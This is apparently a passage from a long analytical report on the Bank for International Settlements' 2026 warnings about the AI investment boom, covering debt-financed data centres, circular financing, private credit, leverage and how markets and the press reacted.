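Even if the four booms were a random sample, four busts would be just about compatible with a true bust rate as low as about one half. If 47% of all technology booms ended in a bust, four chosen at random would all do so about 5% of the time ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$). But the sample isn't random, because historians remember manias that ended badly. A list of remembered manias would contain only busts whatever the true rate. A fair test would start with every period of fast investment in a new technology, including those that ended quietly, such as the building of cloud computing in the 2010s.

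The BIS has a better argument for overinvestment that does not depend on counting booms. Technology companies may believe that only a few will dominate AI, so each spends heavily to avoid being left behind. Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion. If each spends $40 billion, together they make $20 billion. If each fears losing and spends $60 billion, together they lose $20 billion, even though the market is as valuable as they expected. Railway companies that built competing lines between the same towns had the same problem.

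In the BIS's model of such a contest, companies commit between $2 trillion and $4.5 trillion to AI over 2025–30. The more they commit, the less the sector as a whole keeps after paying for the investment and servicing its debts. This surplus can turn negative in the bad scenario, in which productivity is 50% lower than hoped and some financing disappears. The model shows how investors can be right about a technology and still lose money on it, but it doesn't estimate the probability of a loss, because the 50% is an assumption.

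### Why AI might be different

A box in the same chapter gives the main reason the historical parallel could fail. Steam engines, electricity and computers gave workers better tools, whereas AI could help produce knowledge. If AI systems could improve themselves and generate new ideas, the number of ideas people can have would no longer limit economic growth. The BIS cites 2023 work by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who argue that growth could then keep accelerating if AI became a close enough substitute for human labour.

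Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, whose 2026 work the BIS also cites, argue that when a job consists of tasks that all have to be done, the slowest task limits how fast the job can be finished. If AI does 90% of a project instantly and people need as long as before for the other 10%, the project goes ten times faster, and further improvement in AI at that 90% adds nothing. The BIS adds that weak demand could also limit automation, because workers who lose their wages to it buy less, and companies may eventually find that automating the next task isn't profitable.

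The BIS simulated four possible futures up to 2060. In one, output keeps growing at its historical 2% a year, and in another, AI permanently raises that rate by a fixed amount. In a third, transformative case, growth accelerates and labour's share of income falls towards zero. In the last, weak demand halts automation, and growth rises at first but later drops below its historical trend.

Transformative growth would make it much easier for AI investment as a whole to pay off, because more income would go to the owners of capital. It would not guarantee a good return on the data centres of 2025 and 2026. In the BIS's simulation, such growth also raises the natural rate of interest, the rate that keeps inflation stable, and higher interest rates reduce the present value of distant profits. Competition could also pass much of the gain to customers. Chips bought in 2026 have only a few years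 to earn back their cost, whereas a railway line opened in 1847 could carry trains for decades and still be profitable for a later owner. If the large gains from AI arrive in the late 2030s, most of the money will go to whoever owns the chips in use then.

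## Debt and leverage behind the rally

Gelonghui's account of the September assessment gives no amounts for the rising leverage of large American technology companies and does not identify the lenders. The BIS had published more about AI borrowing earlier in the year, mainly in its June annual report, and its general manager discussed it again in Mumbai four days before the assessment. These sources help to show who would lose money if the AI boom ended and how debt could deepen a fall in share prices.

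### From cash flow to debt

Much of the borrowing pays for the data centres of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest ones. The BIS puts AI-related capital expenditure by five of them, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, at more than $1 trillion over 2025 and 2026. That total probably includes some spending that has little to do with AI, because companies seldom report AI investment separately. Amazon's capital expenditure, for example, includes warehouses.

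These companies used to pay for such spending mostly with cash their businesses generated. Free cash flow is the part of that cash left after capital expenditure. A company that generates $120 billion and spends $90 billion on data centres has $30 billion left for dividends, share buybacks or savings. If it spends $140 billion instead, its free cash flow is minus $20 billion, and it has to use its savings, sell new shares or borrow. In June the BIS wrote that the five companies' commitments were outpacing their earnings and free cash flow, and that some were issuing debt to raise the rest.

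In January the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (BIS, 2026) had already predicted that companies would need to turn from cash flow to debt to fund the coming investment. By 10 September *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability* (Hernández de Cos, 2026) described the largest firms' capital expenditure as "now outpacing their cash flows". After the assessment, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a BIS bulletin of 27 October, reported that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet deals were financing a rising share of AI infrastructure. In November the ECB wrote that AI firms were still adding debt, and it separately studied big technology companies' growing presence in the euro bond market. Apart from the ECB's, these texts all come from the BIS, and they draw on much the same company accounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent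 sources would be.

Borrowing could grow much further if a widely quoted forecast of AI investment proves right. Hernández de Cos said in Mumbai that global AI investment could rise from around $500 billion at the time of his speech to between $3 trillion and $4 trillion by 2030. He attributed the forecast to "industry participants", so it is not a BIS estimate. In a chart in its annual report, the BIS attributes the same range to Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

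The two BIS texts also differ on what the sum covers. In the speech it reads like a yearly amount, because the $500 billion is presumably one year's spending. The chart plots it as total spending from 2025 to 2030. Investment would hardly have to grow to reach that total, since six years at $500 billion already come to $3 trillion. If the sum is yearly, investment would have to grow by 57% to 68% every year from 2026 and would total roughly $7 trillion to $9 trillion over the five years to 2030.

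Lenders had begun to charge slightly more for the added risk. A credit default swap works like insurance against a borrower's failure to pay, and it costs more when investors think default is more likely. The BIS averaged this cost for 14 AI companies with sound credit ratings, including Alphabet, Oracle and TSMC. The average had risen since January 2025, but the chart's scale goes up to only 0.2 percentage points, or $2 million a year on $1 billion of debt. The average could still hide one weak borrower, since a 1.4-point rise for one company would raise it by only 0.1 points if the other 13 stayed the same.

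The January bulletin described share prices as having run far ahead of pricing in debt markets. The two can be consistent, because a lender receives the agreed interest at best, while shareholders keep whatever profit is left above it. A riskier plan with a larger possible payoff can therefore make a company's shares more valuable and its bonds less valuable.

### Leases with exit clauses

Some of the borrowing doesn't appear among the technology companies' own debts. According to a March 2026 article in Insurance Journal, private investment funds and industry partners usually set up a separate company, or vehicle, to own a data centre or its chips. The vehicle borrows from a small group of lenders. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake and signs a long lease or promises to buy the computing capacity, and its payments service the vehicle's debt. BIS economists called this "shadow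 borrowing" because the hyperscaler takes on a debt-like obligation that stays mostly off its balance sheet.

The June report adds that many of the long leases contain exit clauses. A hyperscaler might, for example, rent a data centre for 20 years at $1 billion a year, with the right to leave after four. American accounting rules require it to record a liability when the lease starts, but only for the years it must pay for or is reasonably certain to use. With future rent discounted at 5% a year, that liability would be about $12.5 billion if the company's managers expect to stay for all 20 years and about $3.5 billion if they expect to leave after four.

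If the hyperscaler leaves after four years, the vehicle still owes most of its debt and owns a building full of four-year-old chips. The lenders bear the loss unless the hyperscaler has given them a guarantee. BIS economists noted in March that some vehicles had such guarantees, in which case part of the loss falls on the hyperscaler just when it is trying to cut costs. Outsiders can't easily tell who would bear the loss because companies disclose the terms poorly.

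The BIS also saw a risk that borrowers would pledge the same asset more than once. If chips worth $5 billion secure two loans of $4 billion each, each lender believes it has ample security, but together they have $5 billion of chips for $8 billion of loans.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in its own customer. The supplier is usually a chip maker or hyperscaler, and the customer is an AI lab or a neocloud (a newer company that rents out AI computing) that commits to buying chips or computing power over several years. The simplified deal below, for chips that cost $4 billion to make, shows how the money moves.

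| Step | Chip maker | AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Pays $10 billion for new shares in the lab | Receives $10 billion |
| Chip order | Receives $10 billion and reports it as revenue, with a profit of $6 billion | Pays $10 billion and receives the chips |
| Position afterwards | $4 billion less cash, and shares that cost $10 billion | Same cash as before, and chips that cost $10 billion |

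The revenue is real in that the chip maker has delivered working chips, but no outside customer has paid for them yet. In effect, the chip maker has exchanged chips that cost it $4 billion for shares in its customer, the lab. Whether that was a good trade depends on the lab later selling enough AI services.

There is a reasonable case for such deals. Suppliers in other industries also finance their customers, and a chip maker may know more than a bank does about a lab's prospects. A young lab with little profit can pay in shares for equipment it could not otherwise afford.

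If the lab fails, the chip maker loses its $10 billion stake and the lab's future orders at the same time, whereas with an ordinary customer it would lose only the orders. Its shareholders could lose much more. If they had valued the $6 billion yearly profit from those orders at 20 times, $120 billion of the chip maker's market value depended on the lab continuing to buy. Other suppliers would suffer too, because the lab would stop paying for computing power and the companies that rent it out would need fewer chips.

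The BIS collected the multi-year commitments that AI labs, hyperscalers and chip makers had announced by April 2026 and separated circular deals from ordinary ones. It concluded that circular deals and leaseback arrangements together accounted for "a sizeable share of sector-wide financing and forward revenue". The data come from company announcements, filings and press estimates. Companies can delay or renegotiate announced purchases, so the size of the commitments is a poor guide to how much money has changed hands.

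### Private credit

Private credit funds lend money that they raise from insurers, pension funds and wealthy individuals. Suppose a neocloud builds a $20 billion data centre for the lab, using $4 billion of its own money and a $16 billion loan from such a fund. The fund raised $12 billion of that loan from investors and borrowed the other $4 billion from a bank.

If the lab stops paying and the data centre sells for $10 billion, the neocloud loses its whole $4 billion and the fund recovers $10 billion of its $16 billion. The fund has to repay the bank first, so the bank loses nothing and the fund's investors lose $6 billion, half of what they put in. The bank loses money only if the data centre sells for less than $4 billion.

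Banks in such a chain are fairly safe unless the losses are severe. Private credit also has an advantage over bank lending because many of its investors cannot withdraw their money at short notice, and a fund that does not have to sell can wait for a better price. But supervisors see less of it. In June, *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026) reported the BIS's finding that AI funding was passing through loosely regulated private credit channels. The BIS described banks' exposure to these funds as growing and opaque, and noted that banks and funds were also linked through insurance companies.

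The March text also identified ways trouble could reach banks before any data centre lost its tenant. A vehicle with a 20-year lease may have a loan that runs for only five years. If private lenders have become cautious when the loan comes due, the vehicle may be unable to replace it, even though the hyperscaler is still paying rent. The vehicle would then draw on the credit line its bank had promised.

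Direct lending funds, the main players in private credit, quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. The BIS found that these loans were larger than loans to other sectors but had similar lengths and interest rates. That could mean the funds were charging too little for the concentration of risk, or that the borrowers were no riskier than others. Funds that take money from individual savers already faced growing withdrawal requests, and some sold assets to meet them although their contracts did not require it.

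Private credit could also lose money if AI succeeds. The BIS's *AI disruption in private credit* (2026) examined business development companies, American funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized firms. They had lent about $115 billion to software firms, a fifth of all their lending, and generative AI could take customers away from some of those firms. The loans had not suffered by July, and according to the paper, the funds' own low debt and the loans' collateral might limit any wider damage. Lending to both data centres and software firms may spread a fund's risk, because AI is unlikely to disappoint and to replace most software at the same time, but a sudden rise in interest rates would hurt both groups of borrowers.

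### Household shares and margin debt

Most people with money in AI shares own them directly or through a fund and have not lent to data centres. The BIS argued in June that they now own enough shares for a large fall in prices to affect the whole economy. The value of American households' shares has more than doubled relative to their income since 2010, to roughly twice their yearly disposable income. A 20% fall in share prices would therefore cost them about 40% of a year's disposable income. If they spent 3 cents less for every dollar lost, which is within the usual range of economists' estimates, their spending would fall by 1.2% of that income. In 2010, the same fall in share prices would have reduced spending by about half as much relative to income.

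This may overstate the effect, since wealthy households own most American shares and can keep up their spending after a loss. But the effect would extend beyond the United States. American shares make up about 64% of the MSCI world index that the BIS cited, so a 20% fall in them alone would take almost 13% off the value of a fund that tracks it.

Investors who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell when prices fall, while households that own their shares outright can wait for a recovery. Jinrongjie reported in mid-September that margin debt, which investors borrow from brokers against their securities, had risen by 77% in 14 months to more than $1.5 trillion. That implies a starting level of about $850 billion. The increase followed the tariff scare of 2025, when falling share prices had probably reduced borrowing, so a later starting point would give a smaller rise.

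Margin debt usually rises with share prices because more valuable shares can secure larger loans. This time it seems to have risen faster than prices. The S&P 500 fell by 19% during the tariff scare, to a closing low of about 4,980 in April 2025, then rose by just over 55% to 7,748 in early September 2026. Still, $1.5 trillion of margin debt is only a few per cent of the value of all American shares, and some of the loans have nothing to do with AI. The total also excludes other leverage, such as options and much hedge fund borrowing.

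A small example shows how leverage forces sales. A fund has $100 of shares and $50 of debt, so its equity, the part that belongs to its investors, is $50. Its rule is to keep assets at twice equity. If share prices fall by 10%, it has $90 of shares and still owes $50, which leaves $40 of equity. The rule now allows only $80 of shares, so the fund must sell $10 worth and use the money to repay debt. In general,

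$$\text{forced sale} = (\lambda - 1)\, f A$$

where $A$ is the value of the shares before the fall, $f$ the fall as a fraction and $\lambda$ the ratio of assets to equity that the fund maintains. A fund without debt has a $\lambda$ of 1 and sells nothing. At a ratio of 3, the same 10% fall would force a sale of $20.

The sale can lower prices again. If they fall another 2%, the fund has to sell a further $1.60 of shares, and so on, until the original 10% fall has become about 12%. The same rule makes the fund buy when prices rise. After a 10% rise it has $110 of shares and $60 of equity, so it borrows $10 to buy more. Leverage of this kind therefore adds to a rally before it adds to a fall.

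Leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise a multiple of a day's return on an index or a single share, follow this kind of rule every day, unlike ordinary margin accounts. American brokers usually lend up to half the price of a share, and industry rules require the investor's own stake to stay above 25% of the shares' current value. The table compares a leveraged fund with a margin account after a single fall in prices, starting from $100 of shares and $50 of debt.

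| Fall in share prices | Sale by a fund that keeps assets at twice equity | Sale by a margin account with a 25% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | None |
| 20% | $20 | None |
| 30% | $30 | None |
| 40% | $40 | $20 |

The margin investor reaches the limit only after prices have fallen by a third, and can then add cash instead of selling. Many brokers set stricter limits, and investors who hold a single volatile chip stock reach them sooner than those who hold the whole market. A 10% correction would therefore force few sales from ordinary margin accounts but could force many from leveraged funds. Total margin debt, the figure usually quoted in headlines, does not measure how close investors are to their limits.

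### The strength of the largest companies

The main argument against alarm is that the biggest spenders can afford their debts. In January BIS economists judged that the risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate", although they added that the boom depended on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations. The June report supports the view that the risks are moderate. Its chart shows the five hyperscalers borrowing less than $160 billion a year, including a Bank of America forecast for 2026, while their capital expenditure averages more than $500 billion a year. New debt therefore paid for less than a third of that spending, and some of the debt may have replaced older loans. The borrowing figures exclude borrowing by separate vehicles.

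A very profitable company can also carry a lot of debt. One that earns $100 billion a year before interest and owes $150 billion at 5% pays $7.5 billion a year in interest, so its earnings could fall by more than 90% and still cover the payments.

The argument is much weaker for other borrowers. Oracle, one of the five, began the boom with far more debt relative to its profits than the other four. Many AI labs and neoclouds depend on new money from investors. The BIS was also concerned about the engineering and construction firms that build data centres, because their balance sheets are comparatively weak. A contractor that earns $1 billion before interest and owes $8 billion at 9% pays $720 million in interest, so its earnings would no longer cover the interest if they fell by more than 28%.

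The hyperscalers' strength does not protect these weaker companies and could even add to their losses. If income from AI disappoints, a hyperscaler can defend its finances by cancelling orders and using the exit clauses in its leases. That would make its lenders safer, but its suppliers would lose revenue they had counted on to repay their own loans. The damage could be large in countries that export AI equipment. Hernández de Cos said that five firms accounted for about 43% of South Korea's export earnings in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier.

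## How markets, officials and the press responded

American share prices fell on Monday 14 September 2026, the probable release date of the BIS assessment, and again the next day. Market reporters mainly blamed expensive oil, rising interest rates and a call by AI developers for slower development. There is no good evidence that the BIS moved prices, though a small effect would have been almost impossible to detect.

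### Two days of falling share prices

Investors were already nervous before the release. On 24 August the yield on ten-year US government bonds was 4.70%, according to Newsday (2026). The US Treasury had just announced it would buy back more of its own bonds, which tends to raise their price and so lower the yield. Analysts doubted this would achieve much, because the purchases were small and did nothing about the government's large debts or the high oil price caused by the war with Iran. The yield passed 5% three weeks later.

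On Friday 11 September the US government published high inflation figures. That weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that AI developers must slow the progress of their models to deal with new safety risks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, publicly agreed. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) put these calls for a slowdown first among the causes of Monday's losses.

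| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| Thursday 10 September | Pablo Hernández de Cos, the BIS's general manager, gives his speech on AI in Mumbai |
| Friday 11 September | US inflation figures come out high |
| 12–13 September | Amodei publishes his essay |
| Monday 14 September | The BIS probably releases its assessment; Christine Lagarde of the ECB calls AI valuations "very high"; the ten-year US yield passes 5%; US shares fall |
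| Tuesday 15 September | Gelonghui reports the assessment at 8:55 a.m. in Beijing; the ECB releases a podcast with Boris Vujčić; US shares fall again |
| Wednesday 16 September | The US Federal Reserve is due to decide on interest rates, with traders putting the chance of an increase at 88% |

Gelonghui does not give the time of the BIS release. Its news item appeared almost five hours after Monday's close in New York, so the BIS could have published before, during or after American trading.

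The market as a whole did not fall much on either day. The next table compares both days with 23 June, when investors sold chip shares heavily, according to Business Today's *Wall Street Slides As AI Spending Fears Hammer Chip Stocks* (2026). The figures for 15 September come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026).

| Index | 23 June | 14 September | 15 September |
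|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.44% | −0.48% | −0.52% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −2.21% | −0.56% | −0.84% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | −0.09% | −0.29% | −0.69% |
| S&P 500 technology sector | −3.7% | −1.67% | Not given |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | −7.9% | −5.86% | Not given |

The S&P 500 lost 1.0% over the two September days, which was far from a correction. It closed at 7,580, still about 3% above its close on 23 June.

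Chip shares were the exception. Jinrongjie reported that the Philadelphia chip index fell 5.86%, its worst day since 1 July. Xinhua did not give the chip index, but technology was the weakest of the 11 sectors in its report. According to headlines on the Sina Finance page that carried Gelonghui's item, Nvidia had lost more than 3%, and chip shares had slumped worldwide because of fears of an AI slowdown. Another headline there confirmed that the ten-year yield had passed 5%.

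dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) reported that stocks fell sharply in early trading on Monday and partly recovered before the close. trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026), from the Austrian news agency APA, credited the recovery partly to easing oil prices, whereas Xinhua reported that oil rose. These accounts can both be right, because Brent crude, the international benchmark, traded above $107 a barrel on Monday, according to Jinrongjie, but settled at $105.68, still 1% higher than on Friday.

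### Whether the BIS moved prices

Economists usually measure the effect of an announcement with an event study. They estimate how a share would have moved without the announcement and subtract that from how it did move:

$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

Here $R$ is the share's actual return on the day, $R_m$ is the market's return, $\beta$ is how strongly the share usually responds to the market, and $\alpha$ is its usual drift. The difference, $AR$, is the abnormal return. Economists estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the months before the event.

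If chip shares usually move 1.8 times as much as the S&P 500, and their daily drift is close to zero, that index's 0.48% fall on 14 September would explain a 0.9% fall in the chip index. The chip index fell 5.86%, so its abnormal return was about −5.0%. Something bad for chip makers in particular had happened, or investors now expected it to.

If abnormal returns on the chip index had a standard deviation of 2.5% a day, which is plausible for a summer in which the index once lost 7.9% in a session, then that day's −5.0% was two standard deviations below normal, barely enough to be statistically significant by the conventional test. If a BIS report took 1% off chip shares, the effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. Detecting it would require averaging the returns after about 24 similar releases, which would take eight years because the BIS publishes three market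 overviews a year.

Even a significant abnormal return would not show what caused it, because the developers' call for a slowdown hit the same shares in the same session. Altman also confirmed that OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing to 2027, Xinhua reported. The delay may leave the company relying for longer on private investors, suppliers and lenders instead of raising money by selling shares to the public. Investors therefore had a new reason on Monday to worry about the financing of AI, separate from the BIS assessment.

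Futures on the main American indices trade almost around the clock, so anyone who knew the exact time of the release could test its effect over a shorter window, by comparing prices half an hour before and after it. A release after 8:30 a.m. Basel time, when the Tokyo stock exchange closes, could not have caused any of Monday's losses in Japanese chip shares.

Sector returns fit the developers' call better than they fit the BIS's concern about leverage. Communication services, a sector dominated by Alphabet and Meta, rose 2.79% on Monday, so at least one of the two companies probably did well. Both are spending heavily on data centres, and their shares should have suffered if investors had been selling because of large technology companies' debts. Slower AI development would reduce chip makers' sales but could save their largest customers money. Alphabet might also benefit if its rivals Anthropic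 and OpenAI slowed down. This evidence is only suggestive, because either company could have had good news of its own, and both can carry more debt than weaker borrowers such as Oracle.

Reporters gave similar explanations for Monday's trading. Venema (2026), in *Stocks Slip on AI Safety Worries, Rising Oil Prices*, pointed to the selling of AI shares, energy costs and government bond yields. trend.at also blamed the debate about AI safety, especially for the fall in chip shares. These accounts do not mention the BIS in their headlines or opening lines. This is only weak evidence that its assessment did not drive the selling, because reporters write within minutes of the close and cannot test their explanations. A warning from the head of an AI company is also a more obvious story than a central bankers' periodical.

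Rising bond yields could have caused a larger fall in share prices than the market had on either day. The ten-year yield rose by 0.3 percentage points between 24 August and 14 September. If investors therefore want a return of 7.3% instead of 7%, a share with a $1 dividend growing by 2% a year falls 6% in value, from $20 to $18.9. If the dividend grows by 4% a year, the fall is 9%, because more of the share's value depends on distant dividends. 24/7 Wall St. similarly explained Tuesday's losses, saying the expected increase in interest rates was hurting growth companies sensitive to them. The Dow, which depends less on technology than the Nasdaq does, fell more than twice as much on Tuesday as on Monday, so the selling had probably spread beyond AI.

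The BIS assessment was also likely to have little effect on share prices because they respond to news, and the assessment, as Gelonghui described it, contained little. Companies had already published their debts. Investors had sold chip shares over the same worry on 23 June, when Business Today attributed the losses to doubts about the sustainability of debt-funded AI spending and the prospect of tighter Federal Reserve policy. There was a new figure on corporate debt in mid-September, but it came from the rating agency Fitch, which put the default rate in American private credit at a record 6.3%, according to another headline on the Sina page.

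A summary of known facts can still move prices if it changes what investors expect other investors or regulators to do. A fund manager might conclude from the assessment that supervisors will soon make it harder for banks to lend to data centres. But such a conclusion may take weeks to affect prices, and an event study cannot isolate one report's effect over that long because too much else happens.

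### Headlines about a bubble

The only evidence of press coverage of the assessment is two short Chinese-language items, from Gelonghui and METROHK, which is too little to tell how widely the press reported it. Their headlines are quite different, as were headlines on other BIS statements in 2026.

| Report | BIS statement covered | Headline in English |
|---|---|---|
| Gelonghui | September assessment | BIS warns that the AI rally shows signs of fragility; surge in debt raises new worries |
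| METROHK | September assessment | BIS warns of rising risk of an AI stock bubble |
| The Star | Speech of 10 September | AI boom poses new financial stability risks, BIS head says |
| Jones | June annual report | BIS says debt, AI boom and fragilities raise global risks |
| Dagens PS | June annual report | The central banks' bank warns of an AI bubble |

The two June reports came out on the same day. Jones's Reuters article, *BIS says debt, AI boom and fragilities raise global risks*, began with public debt, then turned to financial fragilities and the sustainability of the AI boom. Dagens PS's *Centralbankernas bank varnar för AI-bubbla* (2026), from the Swedish news agency TT, listed a bursting AI bubble first among the dangers. The wording matters because a reader who saw only METROHK's headline would think the BIS had judged shares to be overpriced.

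Gelonghui attributes the remark on investors' caution to the report, while METROHK attributes it to a BIS official. The official may have repeated the report's wording to journalists, or one outlet may have got the attribution wrong.

Gelonghui's three-sentence report and its headline contain no caveats. The Star carried a longer Reuters article on the Mumbai speech, which included an important one. Hernández de Cos compared the AI boom with the railway and dotcom booms, but added, "I do not say that this is where the AI boom must lead." He thought the speed and scale of the investment justified "some caution". The article also reported his view that job losses were limited so far, but that there were early signs of them in customer service, programming and administration.

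When an official text contains several warnings, editors choose which one to put in the headline. Andrew Bailey's late-August warning for the Financial Stability Board, for example, covered both AI-driven cyberattacks and leverage in share markets. Seers put the cyber risk in the headline of *AI driven cyber risk top concern global financial stability watchdog says* and mentioned leverage further down, as an emerging concern. Someone who reads only the headlines could therefore think that Bailey had not warned about the stock market and that the BIS had declared a bubble.

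### The ECB's warnings

Lagarde's remarks on Monday and Vujčić's podcast on Tuesday followed an ECB staff analysis dated 17 August by Malin Andersson, Johannes Breckenfelder, Stefano Corradin, Kalin Nikolov and Maria Antonietta Viola.

Lagarde said that nobody could know when a correction would come. Vujčić said that the valuations might or might not turn out to be justified. He was more worried about the amount of money at stake, which he called large and still growing. Jinrongjie nevertheless used the phrase "bubble alarm" in the headline of its article on the ECB, although the phrase does not appear in the remarks it quotes from Vujčić.

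Vujčić included forward ratios among those that investors had seldom if ever seen so high, but the S&P 500's forward P/E was close to its ten-year average in early September. He may have meant particular AI companies. His claim is a much better fit for the CAPE, which Jinrongjie cited to support him.

The five ECB economists argued that a correction would be a financial stability concern for the euro area, not only a loss for people who had bought technology shares. Their figures are not enough to show this. Euro area households, pension funds and insurers together own about €880 billion of shares in the seven largest American companies. If those shares fell by 20%, the owners would lose about €176 billion, or roughly €500 per inhabitant of the euro area. That loss would not by itself endanger banks, because it is about 1% of the euro area's yearly output and most of the owners have not borrowed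 to buy the shares.

The stronger argument is that if Europeans who hold these shares through index funds responded to losses by withdrawing money, the funds would have to sell European shares as well as American ones. Jinrongjie also reported the argument that governments and central banks had less room to help than in 2000, because interest rates were already low and public debt was high. The point about debt is sound, but the point about low rates is odd, since the same article reports a ten-year US yield above 5%. Inflation was the more obvious obstacle in September 2026, because a central bank that is raising rates in response to expensive oil cannot easily cut them to support share prices.

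Vujčić also named geopolitical conflict and unsustainable public finances as dangers, and Gelonghui's account of the BIS assessment includes both. Jinrongjie described a growing "chorus" of central bankers. Their agreement carries less weight because the institutions study the same markets and their officials know one another well. Hernández de Cos, for example, sat on the ECB's Governing Council until 2024 as governor of the Bank of Spain.

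### Investors and politicians who saw it differently

The research firm Macro Risk Advisors was considerably gloomier than the central banks about the near future. According to Jinrongjie, it warned that an increase in American interest rates that week could set off a fall of about 10% in the S&P 500, which would have taken the index from Monday's close to about 6,860. But traders already expected the increase. Markets had priced in an 88% chance of a quarter-point rise, equivalent to about 0.22 percentage points, so the surprise would have been only 0.03 points if the Federal Reserve went ahead. A 10% fall would have needed a further shock, such as a sign that many more increases were coming.

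Yang Delong, a Chinese fund economist, took the opposite view of the same decision. The headline of his Sina Finance column predicted that share prices would rebound in the fourth quarter once the increase had happened.

President Donald Trump objected to the developers' call for a slowdown and spoke of a "conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to another Sina headline. He was criticising Anthropic and OpenAI, not the BIS. His position still mattered to investors because a government that wanted more data centres made a sudden end to the building boom less likely, though it did not ensure that the data centres would earn enough to repay the loans that financed them.

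## What happened after this and earlier BIS warnings

The BIS had expressed concern about highly priced shares or the AI boom four times in the year before the September 2026 assessment. Anyone who sold an S&P 500 index fund on the first occasion, when the BIS released its *Quarterly Review* on 15 September 2025, would have missed a gain of about 15% before dividends over the next year. The index closed at 6,615 that day and at 7,580 exactly a year later. Several narrower investments, including software shares, silver and chip makers, fell sharply during that year.

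### Five warnings in a year

| BIS text | Phrase | Broad share prices afterwards | Technology shares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2025 | "despite high valuations" | S&P 500 up 3% by 15 December; world shares also rose over the autumn | Nasdaq Composite up 3% by 15 December |
| 8 December 2025 | "stretched equity valuations" | Modest gains by 5 March | Magnificent 7 lagged the rest of the S&P 500 |
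| 16 March 2026 | "richly valued technology companies" | Record highs in the US, South Korea and Japan by June | Chip makers led the rally; Micron up 242% in the second quarter |
| 28 June 2026 | "protracted investment bust" | S&P 500 up about 3% between 23 June and 15 September | US-listed chip shares about 19% below their June peak in July |
| 14 September 2026 | "increasingly cautious" (translated from Chinese) | No crash by early October | Anthropic's new shares 45% above their offer price on 4 December |

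The periods and indices differ, so the table is a better guide to the direction of market moves than to their size. The September 2026 assessment has no three-month return because the three months end on 14 December. Three months is also a short period for judging a warning. The S&P 500 typically rises or falls by about 8% in a quarter, so a 3% gain is weak evidence either way.

In September 2025, a year before its assessment of the AI rally, the BIS was already describing markets in general as vulnerable. The BIS (2025) was then concerned mainly with tariffs and public debt, and it mentioned AI as a reason for the strength of large technology shares. Volatility was low, and the extra interest that companies paid to borrow, compared with governments, had reached its lowest level in a decade. Central Banking's *BIS warns of elevated equity prices amid ‘sanguine’ markets* quoted the remark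 that high share valuations "sit oddly" with worries about public finances. Hyun Song Shin told reporters that markets were "vulnerable to repricing from bad news", according to Hindustan Times' *Mkt rally conceals deep cracks in world economy, BIS warns* (2025).

Bad news soon came when First Brands, an American maker of car parts, went bankrupt on 29 September 2025 and the trade dispute between the United States and China escalated on 10 October. The BIS marked both events on its chart of share prices. World share prices went through a correction towards the end of November but still finished above their level of early September. Shin's remark held up in the sense that prices did react to bad news, though not by enough to cause a loss for anyone who had held shares since the summer.

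Over the twelve months to September 2026, the BIS's concern moved from share prices to investor sentiment and then to the financing of data centres. By December 2025 it was asking what would follow "any swing in investor sentiment", and in March it reported that sentiment had already partly swung. In June it turned to the investment itself, placing the sustainability of the AI boom among the main pressure points for the world economy. In September it added technology companies' growing leverage to its concerns.

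Investors were in a very different mood in June than in March. Dolan (2026), in *BIS dares to blaspheme as AI bubble fears wane*, wrote that the BIS had issued its June warning just as investors seemed "increasingly reluctant to second-guess" the boom. The headline of *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described the boom as "headed for a reckoning". This was stronger than the BIS's own wording, which was that disappointing returns "could trigger a sudden pullback in financing".

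### The move out of large American shares

The March 2026 overview is the BIS's most detailed account of what happened after one of its own warnings. Between 29 November 2025 and 5 March 2026, investors moved money from large American technology companies to banks, energy producers, industrial firms and smaller companies. They also shifted from American funds to European and emerging-market ones. The BIS found that the technology companies' earnings were good, but their plans to increase capital expenditure even further made investors fear that future profits would disappoint.

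The broad indices hid much of this. If the Magnificent 7 make up 35% of an index and fall by 5% while all the other shares rise by 5%, the index still gains 1.5%.

Volatility can be hidden in the same way. For an index of many companies of similar size,

$$\sigma_I \approx \sigma\sqrt{\rho}$$

where $\sigma_I$ is the volatility of the index, $\sigma$ the volatility of a typical share and $\rho$ the average correlation between shares, which is 1 if they all move together and 0 if they move independently. With a typical volatility of 40% a year and a correlation of 0.25, the index has a volatility of 20%. If shares become more volatile, at 50%, but the correlation drops to 0.16, the index still has a volatility of 20%. In early 2026 index volatility did rise, but the volatility of individual shares rose much more.

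Software companies' shares fell most, losing almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026, because investors feared that AI's success would take away the companies' customers. Part of that fall came before the December warning, and the BIS had been worried about a different problem, expensive shares.

Gold is harder to judge. In December BIS economists found explosive price growth in both gold and American shares. Gold then rose to new highs in January before dropping abruptly at the end of the month. Since the economists had given no date for a fall, there is a reasonable case both that the highs undermined their warning and that the drop supported it.

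Silver, which the December test did not cover, swung even more. After doubling in 2025, it gained more than 50% in January and then lost nearly 30% in one day, which still left it above its price at the start of the year. The BIS found the fall hard to explain by changes in fundamentals and attributed much of its size to forced sales by leveraged funds and investors who had borrowed to buy. This is useful evidence for the BIS's general view of leverage, although the silver market is much smaller than the market for American shares.

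### From mid-September to early December 2026

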